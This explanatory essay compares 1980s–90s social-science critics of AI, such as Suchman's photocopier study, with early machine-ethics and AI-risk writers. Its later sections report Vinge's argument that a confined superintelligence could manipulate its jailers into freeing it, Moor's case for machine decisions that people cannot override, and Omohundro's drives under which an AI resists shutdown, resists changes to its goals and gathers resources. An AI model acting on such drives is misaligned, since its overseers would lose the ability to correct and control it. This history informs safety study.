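# Why science-studies critics of AI in the 1980s and 1990s and the founders of machine ethics and AI risk worked apart

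## Who were the critics, and what was the AI they criticised?

In the 1980s and 1990s, a scattered group of anthropologists, sociologists, historians and computer scientists began to write about artificial intelligence (AI) as the product of particular people, places and funders. Some observed work in AI laboratories. Others watched office workers struggle with "intelligent" equipment, or traced AI funding to the Pentagon. Much of this work belonged to science studies, the field that examines how people and institutions produce scientific knowledge. The field has since expanded to include technology and politics, and is now usually called science and technology studies (STS).

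Another group of writers, some of them active in the same years, asked how a very capable machine with goals of its own would behave, and how to make it behave well. Machine ethics and the study of AI risk grew out of their work. The two groups seem to have had very little to do with each other. Whether they really were so separate, why, and whether the separation did any harm are all open to argument, and the argument is hard to follow without some idea of what AI was then.

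### The AI of the 1980s

The dominant methods in AI from the 1960s to the 1980s were symbolic. A symbol in a program stood for a thing or a fact, such as a block, a patient or a fever. Hand-written rules governed how symbols could combine, and the program searched the possible combinations for one that answered the question. As the historian Thomas Haigh points out in Communications of the ACM, these methods were not based on statistics or probability. Current systems, including chatbots, instead learn statistical patterns from enormous quantities of data.

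Nearly all students of the field learned about SHRDLU, a program Terry Winograd wrote for a 1971 thesis at MIT. It simulated a table of coloured blocks and an imaginary robot arm, took typed commands in English, and answered questions about its own actions. It could do this because its world contained so little. The number of possible action sequences grows explosively as objects are added, and the tabletop kept that number small. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts Winograd's later admission that the famous sample dialogue was carefully scripted and that the program never worked robustly, even within its world of blocks.

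Planning was a large part of this research, and several of the critics made it their main target. An AI planner of the period started with a description of the world as it was, a description of the world as someone wanted it, and a set of actions. The second description was stored in a data structure called the "goal". Each action came with a list of what had to be true before it and what would be true after it. The program searched for a sequence of actions that led from the current state to the goal, and a robot, usually a simulated one, then carried them out. For example, if the goal was to have the red block on the blue one, and a green block sat on the red one, the plan would start by moving the green block.

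By the 1970s many researchers had concluded that clever search was not enough and that a program needed to know a great deal about its subject. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford saw commercial potential in this idea. His group built expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists. The best known, Mycin, dealt with blood infections. One of its rules was roughly that if an organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic, there is some evidence that it is *Bacteroides*. To build such a system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, wrote draft rules and ran them on test cases. The engineer then traced each mistake back through the chain of rules and asked the specialist for a correction. Feigenbaum held that a few hundred well-chosen rules could equal a professional's judgement. The favourite example offered as proof was XCON, which turned customers' orders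 for computers made by the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) into specifications for the factory. Its first release had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

The anthropologists focused on the interview step, which rested on the assumption that an expert's knowledge is a set of statements that the right questions will bring out.

The US military had funded AI since the late 1950s, chiefly through the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA). Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, traces the boom of the early 1980s to a scare about Japan. In 1981 the Japanese government presented its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year computing programme with a budget of $500 million. Feigenbaum praised the project's prospects in a keynote in Tokyo, then toured computer science departments at home, at his own expense,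 to warn of the threat. He and the writer Pamela McCorduck published the warning as a book in 1983. Garvey notes that the Japanese project included no plans for commercial products, but the book helped to set off a round of government spending. DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, launched in 1983 to build AI for military use, was to cost about a billion dollars over a decade. Britain put some $500 million into its Alvey programme, and the European ESPRIT programme had $1.5 billion for five years. Companies invested too, and Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment in 1985 at around $1 billion.

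Some insiders saw trouble early. Opening a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale spoke of "deep unease" and sketched a worst case in which Strategic Computing collapses, the self-driving vehicles fail to roll, the companies lose interest, and everyone hurriedly renames their research. He said some people were calling this the "AI Winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. Much of what he described happened. DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. Firms that had bought software to automate expertise found they needed new experts to look after it, and by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. The programs could not learn, and they were brittle, meaning unreliable when a case fell near or beyond the edge of their rules. Senator adds, as one of the anthropologists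 might have, that diagnosis is a small part of what a doctor does, so a program that diagnosed well did little for doctors.

Historians disagree about whether this was the first such collapse or the second. Garvey and Senator both describe an earlier winter in the 1970s, but Haigh argues in Communications of the ACM that it never happened and that the research community grew steadily through the decade. Both sides may be partly right, since Garvey's evidence concerns ARPA's cuts to favoured laboratories, while Haigh's concerns the growth of the wider field. Historians do not dispute the collapse of the late 1980s. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, between 1995 and 2010.

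### The critics

Lucy Suchman worked as an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC). In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she disputed the idea that human action consists of carrying out plans, using recordings of people trying to operate a photocopier. Diana Forsythe, also an anthropologist and the daughter of two computer scientists, did fieldwork among the builders of expert systems and held posts at Stanford and the University of Pittsburgh. In *Studying Those Who Study Us*, a collection published after her death in 1997, she asks what these builders took for granted about knowledge and about their software's users, and how laboratories maintained inequality between men and women.

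Two British sociologists came to AI from the study of science. Harry Collins worked at the University of Bath, where, according to The Conversation, he developed the "Bath School" approach to the sociology of scientific knowledge; he later moved to Cardiff. In *Artificial experts*, Collins (1990) argued that machines are limited because what a community knows cannot be written down in symbols. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* (1985), Steve Woolgar of Brunel University surveyed what people were saying about AI and expert systems. He found a marked rhetoric of progress and a narrow idea of what sociologists might contribute.

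Three others came from inside computing. Winograd, by then at Stanford, turned from AI to software design and wrote *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) with Fernando Flores, a former Chilean minister. Philip Agre took his doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles. His *Computation and Human Experience* appeared in 1997. Agre called his programme "critical technical practice". As Masis (2025) reconstructs it in *Making AI Philosophical Again*, AI is a kind of philosophy done in mathematics, and its builders should examine the inherited metaphors they work with.

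The third critic, Brian Cantwell Smith, was a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at PARC from 1981 to 1996, according to the University of Toronto's *Brian Cantwell Smith*. He was the first president of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organisation that opposed some military uses of computing. In "The Limits of Correctness" (1985), he explained why proving a program correct does not show that it will do the right thing. Suchman, a colleague at PARC, recalled in the University of Toronto's *In Memoriam* that he "was always a philosopher at heart". Smith died in 2025.

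Paul Edwards, a historian of technology who taught at Stanford and then at Michigan, set AI in the context of Cold War military thinking in *The Closed World* (1996). Alison Adam, who taught in a computing department in Manchester, used feminist theories of knowledge in *Artificial Knowing* (1998) to examine whose knowledge AI systems contained and whose they left out.

These nine people were never one school. In *Histories of artificial intelligence* (2023), Ali, Dick and colleagues find that the early social studies of AI shared a conviction that knowledge is social and embodied and that no formalism will capture it. That description fits Collins and Forsythe well. It fits Edwards less well, since he studied strategy and funding, and it hardly fits Woolgar, who was more interested in how other people drew the line between people and machines than in drawing it himself. Agre wanted to reform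 AI and spent years writing programs to show how.

The critics also argued with scholars in related fields. In 1993 Forsythe published an article in the journal *Social Studies of Science* on how AI researchers understood knowledge. James Fleck, a sociologist who had written on the history of AI, replied in the same journal the next year, and Forsythe answered him. According to Ali and colleagues, they disagreed over whether anthropology or knowledge engineering leaned further towards positivism, roughly the view that knowledge consists of neutral facts to be collected. Forsythe called her answer "STS (re)constructs anthropology", so they also disagreed about the name of the field.

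### The other side, and some terms

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. It belongs on the critics' side because people in the field read both Suchman and Winograd.

The remaining terms describe the other side's work. Machine ethics studies how to make machines take moral considerations into account in their own decisions. AI risk here means the possibility that very capable AI causes a catastrophe, especially by pursuing goals that people did not intend. Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. The term came into general use only in the 2010s, so reading it into a text from 1985 is anachronistic.

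The early writers on machine ethics and AI risk had backgrounds as varied as the critics'. I. J. Good, a British statistician, speculated in 1965 about a machine that could design better machines. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave a paper in 1993 predicting the end of the human era, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, published a book-length plan for "Friendly AI" in 2001. *Moral Machines* (2009), by the ethicist Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen, was an early general account of machine ethics in the narrower sense.

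The table sets representative works from both sides next to each other.

| Year | Critics of AI | Machine ethics and AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | | Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" |
| 1985 | Woolgar, *Why not a Sociology of Machines?*; Smith, "The Limits of Correctness" | |
| 1986 | Winograd and Flores, *Understanding Computers and Cognition* | |
| 1987 | Suchman, *Plans and Situated Actions* | |
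| 1990 | Collins, *Artificial Experts* | |
| 1993 | Forsythe, "Engineering Knowledge" | Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" |
| 1996 | Edwards, *The Closed World* | |
| 1997 | Agre, *Computation and Human Experience* | |
| 1998 | Adam, *Artificial Knowing* | |
| 2001 | | Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI* |
| 2009 | | Wallach and Allen, *Moral Machines* |

The selection is small, but its dates suggest that the two camps did not simply ignore each other. Of the works on the right, only Vinge's appeared while the critics were publishing. Good wrote twenty years before any of them, and Yudkowsky's plan came out three years after Adam's book, the last on the left. The critics therefore had little AI-risk writing to cite in the 1980s, which explains some of their silence. The later writers do not have the same excuse, because they could have read every book in the left-hand column. Most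 of those books, though, dealt with symbolic programs and expert systems, and by 2001 the boom in both had been over for more than ten years.

The puzzle is usually put more strongly, as two groups who worried about the same machines and seldom cited each other. Both claims need testing. The first is more doubtful, because Suchman was writing about a photocopier in an office and Vinge about a machine that nobody had built. The second can be tested by looking for citations, replies and shared conferences, and a handful of good counterexamples would weaken it.

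## What did it mean to treat AI as a social artifact?

Treating AI as a social artifact meant explaining a program's abilities and effects by the people, work and institutions around it. When a program seemed to understand a question, the critics asked who had written its rules, how much of the understanding came from the user, and why anyone had paid for the program. An engineer would probably have looked for the explanation in the code. Suchman (1985) gave a reason for the critics' approach in *Plans and Situated Actions*. She wrote that every tool gives material form to some idea of the activity it supports, so studying the tool is a way to test the idea.

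One of Suchman's examples is an experiment that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel described in 1967. Students asked a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems, and the counsellor answered at random. The students still found advice in the answers. When one answer contradicted another, they supposed that the counsellor had learned something in between or had a deeper purpose. Suchman used the experiment to explain DOCTOR, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum suspected that DOCTOR's apparent intelligence came from the people typing to it. Suchman thought the experiment supported him, since people who can find a purpose behind random answers can easily find one behind a program.

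### The photocopier study

Xerox had heard complaints that one of its large photocopiers was too complicated, which baffled the designers. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices watching people use it for the first time, and found she was as confused as they were. She then studied the same machine with an "expert help system" attached. She submitted the study as her Berkeley dissertation in 1984, and it later became a book. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls it a landmark among principled challenges to cognitive science and "strong" AI, roughly the view that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind.

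The help system was a set of rules that controlled the instructions on a video screen. A user began by answering questions about her originals and the copies she wanted. Her answers selected a plan, a fixed list of steps for that job, and the screen displayed the instructions a few at a time. Each set ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. Whenever the sensors detected a change, the program checked whether the conditions for the plan's last step held. If one did not, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and displayed the instructions for that step. Working backwards let the program skip instructions the user had already carried out.

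The designers assumed that someone who follows instructions is carrying out the plan behind them, so each action shows which step the person has reached. To see what happened in practice, Suchman filmed first-time users of the machine doing jobs she knew gave beginners trouble. She often filmed them in pairs, because two people working together tell each other what they think is going on. She arranged the transcripts in four columns. Two held what the users said and did, one for what the machine could detect and one for what it could not. The other two held what the machine showed the users and the designer's reason for showing it.

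Sometimes the design worked very well. Two users copying a bound document decided to start again with the image reduced. One predicted that the Start button would soon come up, as it had before, and it did. But the program had taken a different route. Because the cover was still closed from the first attempt, the program skipped the instructions for opening the machine, placing the page and closing the cover. The sensors could not detect whether there was a page on the glass.

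Later the same pair had finished a loose master copy of their document and wanted to make two-sided copies from it. The screen again displayed the instruction to open the machine for a bound document. One of them expected it to move on "after it realizes that we've done all that". The other tried raising and lowering a lid on the copier, hoping that "it'll think we're done". Suchman notes that this would have worked with the right lid. The pair saw the two-sided copying as part of the same job, but the program required them to specify that the document was now unbound. Eventually they worked this out and changed their answer.

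Closing the wrong lid caused the most persistent trouble in the study. The copier had a large hinged section called the Bound Document Aid, with a smaller "document cover" inside it. Several pairs of users, told to slide the document cover shut, closed the whole Aid. The sensors registered this, and because the job required the Aid to be open, the screen returned to the instructions for opening it. In conversation, a new instruction usually means that you followed the last one correctly, and the users took it that way. "You must have done that," said one, although her partner pointed out that she had "just banged it down". As the same two screens kept reappearing, different pairs repeated the action, described the job again, or waited for the machine to start by itself. A person giving directions would have noticed the mistake and rephrased. One pair eventually went through the steps again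 and spotted the smaller cover.

Suchman used the term "garden path" for trouble that goes unnoticed until it is too late. In one case, two users wanted four copies of an unbound document of several pages. The feeder could take all the pages at once, but the users assumed they should put them in one at a time, as with older copiers. The table shows the episode in a simplified version of her columns.

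| What the users said or assumed | What the sensors registered | What the screen showed next | What the design took for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each page needs its own run | A document in the feeder | Press Start | All the pages are in the feeder |
| "So it made four of the first?" | Start, then a finished print run | The copies are ready; remove the originals | The job is complete |
| The second page goes in now | An empty feeder, then a full one | Remove the originals | Somebody still has to clear the feeder |

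The users were now waiting for the copier, and the copier would not continue until they acted. Anyone who knew the machine would have heard the question in the second row and explained about the feeder, but the copier did not register the question.

The tapes also allow a rough comparison between the help system and a human helper. When two people worked together, one often read the screen aloud while the other handled the copier. One reader, seeing her partner struggle with a latch, repeated the phrase about lifting it, looked at the picture with her, and later offered to reread another step. She was doing what the designers had hoped the help system would do, using the same words, and it worked because she could see and hear what her partner was doing.

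Because Suchman chose beginners and awkward jobs, the study cannot show how often such systems fail. In a footnote, Suchman considers the objection that a sensor for counting pages would have prevented the garden path. She answers that an observer knows what the users intended from listening to them, so a test is only a substitute for listening. Her answer is fair, since designers have to think of each test in advance. But it also makes the difficulty depend on what a machine can take in, because a machine that could follow the users' talk would have had much more evidence of what they intended.

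Suchman's larger claim was about how people act. The report opens with Thomas Gladwin's contrast between European navigators and those of Truk in Micronesia. The European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage keeping to it. The Trukese navigator sets off towards an objective and responds to the wind, waves, current and stars. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. In Suchman's view, everyone acts as the Trukese navigator does, including the European. A plan is like a map, useful only to a traveller who can also look at the ground. She accepts that people have objectives, but objects that explaining an action by a plan or a goal only restates that the action had a purpose, without explaining how anyone manages to act on one.

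The photocopier study strongly supports Suchman's more modest claim that a program with only a plan and a few sensors will misread people in ways that neither side can easily correct. It supports her general theory of human action much less directly, and for that she relied on other people's research into conversation and the following of instructions. A cognitive scientist could accept everything on the tapes and still conclude that the machine needed a better planner.

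### Did machines belong in sociology?

The users Suchman studied filled in for the machine during a particular job. Collins had a theory of why somebody always has to. People acquire knowledge that can't be put into symbols by belonging to a community, and a machine doesn't belong to one. Machines are still useful because people help them and overlook their mistakes. One of Collins's cases was the pocket calculator. Suppose someone uses it to convert a height of five feet nine inches to centimetres. The calculator displays 175.26, but she writes 175 because she knows that nobody gives a person's height to a tenth of a millimetre. She has supplied the part of the job that depends on knowing how people talk about height, probably without noticing.

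Collins compared intelligent machines to prosthetic devices such as artificial hearts. An artificial heart does some of what a heart does, and only inside a body that can accommodate it. For AI, that body is society. Collins had some experience of trying to fit a machine into society, having worked on an expert system to teach people to grow specialised semiconductor crystals. His theory is bolder than Suchman's because it covers machines in general as well as the people around them. A machine that worked without those people's help could be evidence against it.

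Woolgar asked why sociologists were so sure of the boundary between humans and machines. In *Why not a Sociology of Machines?* he argued that discussions of AI relied on a few key dichotomies, and that words like "intelligence" and "expertise" were flexible enough to support very different verdicts. When a program plays good chess, for instance, an enthusiast can call it intelligent, and a sceptic can conclude that chess never needed much intelligence. Sociologists who reply that the program is still not *social* rely on a distinction they could have studied instead. Woolgar proposed using AI to re-examine sociology's central axiom, that human behaviour is distinctively social.

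Woolgar liked to question the assumptions behind a subject. In the interview *STS as a Program of Ontological Disobedience* (Mikami and Woolgar, 2018), he recalls taking charge of a British research programme called "Virtual Society", whose plan assumed that electronic technology would transform nearly everything. The funders would not let him rewrite the plan, so he added a question mark to the title. The committees let it through, and the chairman noticed a couple of years later. Such questioning can be a good way to open up a subject, but it doesn't produce predictions, so it didn't help readers who wanted to know what an expert system would do next.

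Woolgar had written *Laboratory Life* (1979) with Bruno Latour, using Latour's observations of scientists at the Salk Institute in San Diego. Latour and another French sociologist, Michel Callon, then described human and non-human actors in the same terms, which Woolgar had only raised as a possibility. Callon wrote this way about scallops and the fishermen and marine biologists who took an interest in them. Latour wrote this way about the automatic door closer. A building's owner can pay a porter to shut the door or fit a spring that does it, and a stiff spring will keep out small children as effectively as a surly porter. Latour therefore argued that a sociologist who counts the porter as an actor should also count the spring.

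Collins thought that this gave away everything sociologists of science had gained. He and Steven Yearley attacked it in 1992 in *Epistemological chicken*. The title compares sociologists who dare each other into ever more radical positions to players who dare each other to stay longest in front of an oncoming car. In their reply, *Don't throw the Baby out with the Bath school!* (1992), Callon and Latour said they were accused of bringing back naturalism and technical determinism, roughly the ideas that nature settles what scientists believe and that machines settle how people live. In the case of the scallops, Collins's worry was that a sociologist cannot find out for herself what they do. If she makes their behaviour part of her explanation, she has to take a biologist's word for it, although she had meant to investigate the biologist's authority.

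To prevent this, Collins made it a rule to treat the natural world as though it had no effect on what people perceive. *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"*, a later philosophical discussion, suggests calling him a "sociological foundationalist". He doubted every kind of fact except social facts, which he used to explain the rest, and his opponents objected to this. Callon and Latour replied that only their own approach offered a way out of the quandary in which Collins and Yearley had put themselves. Their reply and the Collins and Yearley paper both appeared in Pickering's *Science as Practice and Culture*, a collection in which David Bloor and Michael Lynch also quarrelled over Wittgenstein. Woolgar remembers it as the book in which scholars who had been allied against philosophers defending the objectivity of science first began to split.

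The disagreement matters for AI because the two camps would describe the photocopier differently. Collins would say that any understanding came from the people. Callon and Latour would put covers, sensors, screens and users on one list and ask what difference each made. On their approach, the sensor that could not count pages contributed to the impasse, just as the users did when they failed to read the instruction about loading pages. Suchman's own method falls somewhere in between. She described the user and the machine as each having a "situation" with its own resources, but said she did not mean that the machine had intentions. She found the two situations badly unequal. In the revised edition of 2007, she turned to how people come to treat humans and machines as alike or different, and what the consequences are.

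Even Callon and Latour's position is far from treating a machine as a goal-directed agent, a system that chooses actions because they serve its objective. A door closer can be an actor in their sense without having any objective. Their vocabulary can describe machines whose conduct matters, but it gives no basis for predicting that conduct.

### Where the word "goal" came from

Agre had learned to build AI programs before he learned to criticise them, and he was interested in how builders used words. During the Second World War, psychologists drafted into military research encountered tracking devices for guns, which followed a moving target and aimed at where it would be. Agre (1997), in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, points out that people could describe such a device as pursuing a goal and anticipating the future. This was exciting because the behaviourists, who then dominated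 psychology, regarded talk about mental processes as unscientific, yet such talk seemed to fit a machine that nobody thought was mysterious.

Agre argues that AI took over the habit and made it the point of the work. The field set out to build systems whose operation people could narrate in words such as "planning", "choosing" and "learning". Each word had an everyday meaning and a technical one, and a successful program needed both. A report that a program is planning to go shopping sounds impressive because of what planning means to people who shop, but the programmer can make that report only because "planning" also has a definition in terms of data structures.

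The word "plan" had a broad and a narrow meaning in AI, and the two were easily confused. *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram, taught AI researchers to talk about plans. It defined a plan as any hierarchical process that can control the order of a series of operations, which could cover almost anything an organism does. In AI, though, a plan came to mean a stored list of symbols that worked much like a computer program. Someone who said that people do not run through such lists therefore seemed, to AI researchers, to be saying that human behaviour has no coherent order. Agre found it almost impossible to state his disagreement without his colleagues hearing it this way.

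Critics often complained about program symbols with names such as REASON, DECIDE and GOAL. Agre granted that the symbols' relation to the human activities of the same name was "suggestive at best". A programmer could rename GOAL as X17 throughout and the program would run as before. But Agre did not accuse AI people of deceiving anybody, and he thought the complaint missed what they cared about. They were committed to a method more than to any particular mechanism, and they expected each mechanism to fail in an instructive way and lead to a better one.

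The builders' choice of problems helped too. In diagrams of the blocks world, the blocks have their names written on them, as though the program's symbols were already attached to the objects. Connecting symbols to objects is difficult for a real robot, but here the designer had done it before the program started. Agre found the same thing in a program he had written as an alternative to planning.

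Agre's account of funding is more complicated than the usual charge that AI served the military. Researchers could study "vision", "learning" and "planning" with considerable freedom, and the funding agencies could use the same words to explain why the research mattered to defence. Agre's own graduate fellowship came from a foundation that supported military research, and he spent part of it reading phenomenology and literary theory. This evidence suggests that military money shaped which problems seemed natural but left individuals a good deal of freedom, including to dissent.

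Whether a word fits a program depends on the program, not on the word's history. A gun that tracks an aircraft does so whatever psychologists call it, and a pilot can usefully predict where the barrel will point next by supposing that the gun is trying to hit the plane. Agre's argument does not rule this out. He shows that the description came easily and that people then stretched it to cover programs it suited much less well.

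### Where the approach worked and where it ran out

The social approach is most useful when a machine performs well in one place and badly in another, because it directs attention to the people who compensate for the machine's shortcomings. Suchman filmed beginners because experienced users work around a system so smoothly that nobody can see them doing it. That is also a reason to distrust a demonstration by the people who built the system. A buyer of expert systems in 1985 would have learned more from her tapes than from a list of their rules.

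But the copier could do very little by itself. It stopped after every few instructions until somebody moved a cover or pressed a button, and when communication broke down, two people were left looking at a screen. A sociologist could also study a program that carries out hundreds of actions before anyone checks, because people still choose its task, build its sensors and deal with the consequences. But studying what those people do would not explain why the program took one action rather than another at the fortieth step.

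Collins might answer that the program's mistakes would pile up without people to correct them. He may be right, but that is a prediction about how well machines work, and the social approach does not supply the evidence for it. Suchman herself had to look beyond the users to explain why the copier's screen kept returning to the latch. She printed the program's six-step procedure and showed which condition sent it back.

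## How did machine ethics and AI-risk writers come to treat AI as an agent with goals?

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, worked on wartime gun-tracking devices. After the war he founded cybernetics, a general theory of control and communication in animals and machines. By 1949 he was worried about machines that learn. In a passage that the magazine Vice quotes, he warned that the more independence people give such a machine, the more it might defy their wishes.

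Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, illustrated the worry with a program that played checkers. The program scored each possible move by adding up weighted numbers for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. Between games it reviewed its record and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had led to wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the objective but could no longer foresee the play.

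This does no harm in checkers. But Wiener imagined a learning machine in charge of a push-button war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it six months earlier. He concluded that people had better be sure "that the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

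Wiener limited this warning to machines that act too fast for people to understand what they are doing and intervene in time. He therefore located the danger partly in the machine's objective and partly in the difference in speed between the machine and its supervisors. Suchman's photocopier users also lost track of what a machine was doing, although that machine was waiting for them to act.

It is unclear how much later writers learned from Wiener. The post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* on LessWrong, a forum where AI-risk writers gathered, remarks on the "strong overlap" with the forum's themes. It sounds as though the poster had noticed a resemblance rather than learned those themes from Wiener. AI-risk writers usually trace their ideas to I. J. Good instead. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky,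 Salamon and colleagues, starts its account with him.

Good (1965) was more hopeful than his successors. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, leading to an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

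Good had a theory of how the first ultraintelligent machine might work, based on artificial neural circuits, but he declined to guess what principles the later ones, designed by machines, would use. Predicting what those later machines will do without knowing their principles requires a description that does not depend on how they work. I think much of the appeal of calling them agents is that it provides such a description.

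Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and doubted that such a machine would be docile. He wrote that it would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. He argued that locking it up would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers could eventually offer them "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and competitors would build machines with fewer restrictions. The argument about rules depends on how companies and armies would behave, which Vinge did not investigate.

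### Making the machine decide well

Machine ethics began with the more practical question of which decisions people should hand over to computers. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, first had to show that computers make decisions at all. He also used a checkers program as an example. It considered several moves, evaluated the resulting positions and selected one, which is what people mean by deciding. Some readers would object that the program is not conscious of deciding, but Moor answered that drivers make complicated decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

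Moor thought that how well a computer makes decisions was a question to settle by testing. In an early evaluation, experts found 75% of Mycin's treatment recommendations acceptable. Weizenbaum, who wrote DOCTOR, had argued that computers should not do the work of judges or psychiatrists, because they would always decide on grounds alien to people. Moor replied that an informed outsider can be competent, and that a computer may be good at treating infections even though it never gets them.

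Moor then rejected three rules limiting what computers may decide. He thought computers should sometimes make decisions that people would like to make, and even decisions that people make better, if the work is dangerous or very dull. He also thought they should sometimes make decisions that people cannot override. If computer-driven cars killed far fewer people, and accidents soared whenever a passenger took over, he thought there would be a persuasive case for preventing passengers from taking over. The one rule he kept was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values.

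Moor was willing to give up the override once a machine had proved competent, whereas Wiener feared a machine that nobody could stop in time. Johnson (2025), a philosopher who denies that computers are moral agents, objects to Moor's remaining rule. She argues in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* that people cannot keep values out of computers' decisions. For example, a program that recommends a drug has to weigh a likely cure against side effects, which requires ranking some values.

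Moor (1985) defined computer ethics as the study of computers' social impact and of policies for using them ethically. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, tried instead to build a moral rule into a planner. They took their title from Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots put people's safety ahead of people's orders. An ordinary planner checked only whether a plan reached its goal, so it could accept a harmful one. In one of their examples, a robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a "softbot", or software robot, is told to free disk space and deletes irreplaceable files.

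Their main addition was a constraint called "dont-disturb". A plan satisfies dont-disturb(C) if no action makes C false anywhere it was true at the start. In symbols, where W₀ is the initial state, Wⱼ is the state after the j-th action, and θ picks out the objects that C is about:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ, for every j and θ.

The sign ⊨ means that the statement holds in that state. For the softbot, C might be "this file still exists or is on tape". Before adding a deletion to its plan, the softbot works out that deleting the file would break C if there is no tape copy. It can then copy the file to tape first or refuse to delete it. If it finds no safe way to free the space, it disobeys the order. A weaker constraint, "restore", makes the softbot tidy up afterwards, for instance by recompressing files it had opened, but an order overrides this constraint if the two conflict.

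The method needed somebody to list the conditions worth protecting. It also assumed that the softbot knew everything relevant about its world and that nothing else changed that world. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged these limits and called their paper a "call to arms". Seven years later, Pynadath and Tambe repeated the phrase in the subtitle of their reply, *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* (2001), which came out of a workshop on intelligent agents.

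Weld and Etzioni also wrote a paragraph about "situated action", the phrase in Suchman's title. They used it for the work of AI researchers who built machines that react to their surroundings without planning. They accepted that such a machine might be safe, but said someone would have to re-engineer it for each new goal and for each user with a different notion of harm. A list of dont-disturb conditions also has to change with the user, but editing it is easier than re-engineering a machine.

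Philosophers soon gave this work a more general form. In "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent" (2000), Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser asked which moral theory a designer should use and how anyone would test the result. Behaving like a human might be too low a standard, since humans behave badly, and moral perfection might take more computation than any machine could manage. In 2006 Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent:

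- Ethical-impact agents have moral consequences, as almost any machine can.
- Implicit ethical agents are safe because of how their designers built them, like an aircraft's autopilot.
- Explicit ethical agents represent moral considerations and reason about them.
- Full ethical agents also have consciousness and free will, as adult humans are usually thought to.

AI-risk writers cared less about moral reasoning, because a machine could reason well about ethics and still pursue other goals. Yudkowsky argued in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) that people wrongly expect an AI to have human motives such as resentment. He thought designers should worry about what goals they give an AI and whether it will keep those goals as it rewrites itself.

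The two groups were also separate socially. Machine ethicists were mostly academics who published in philosophy and AI journals. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a private non-profit. He and his colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. But members of the two groups sometimes spoke at the same events. At a workshop in Memphis in March 2008, the roboticist Ronald Arkin ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines. At the same workshop, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro said that even a chess robot could be dangerous.

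### The chess robot and its off switch

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript, Omohundro defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. His definition applies whether the system uses neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. The agent description is useful because it does not depend on such details. A chess player who leaves her queen undefended against a strong program can predict, without knowing any of its code, that the program will take it. Agre pointed out that a programmer could rename GOAL as X17, but doing so would not change her prediction.

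The method works only if the observer knows the system's objective and the system is good at pursuing it, so it would have been little use with Suchman's photocopier.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that some of an AI system's behaviour is predictable even when the observer does not know its objective, because that behaviour helps with nearly all objectives. Such behaviour serves instrumental goals, which are goals that are useful as steps towards something else.

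1. A system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses the action that does best by its objective.
2. Its predictions cover the system itself, including its off switch, its program and its supplies.
3. Under most objectives, it will achieve less if someone switches it off, changes its objective or takes away its resources.
4. It will therefore tend to prevent these things, and to acquire more resources, unless something in its design counteracts the tendency.
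5. This holds even if nobody mentioned survival or power in the objective.

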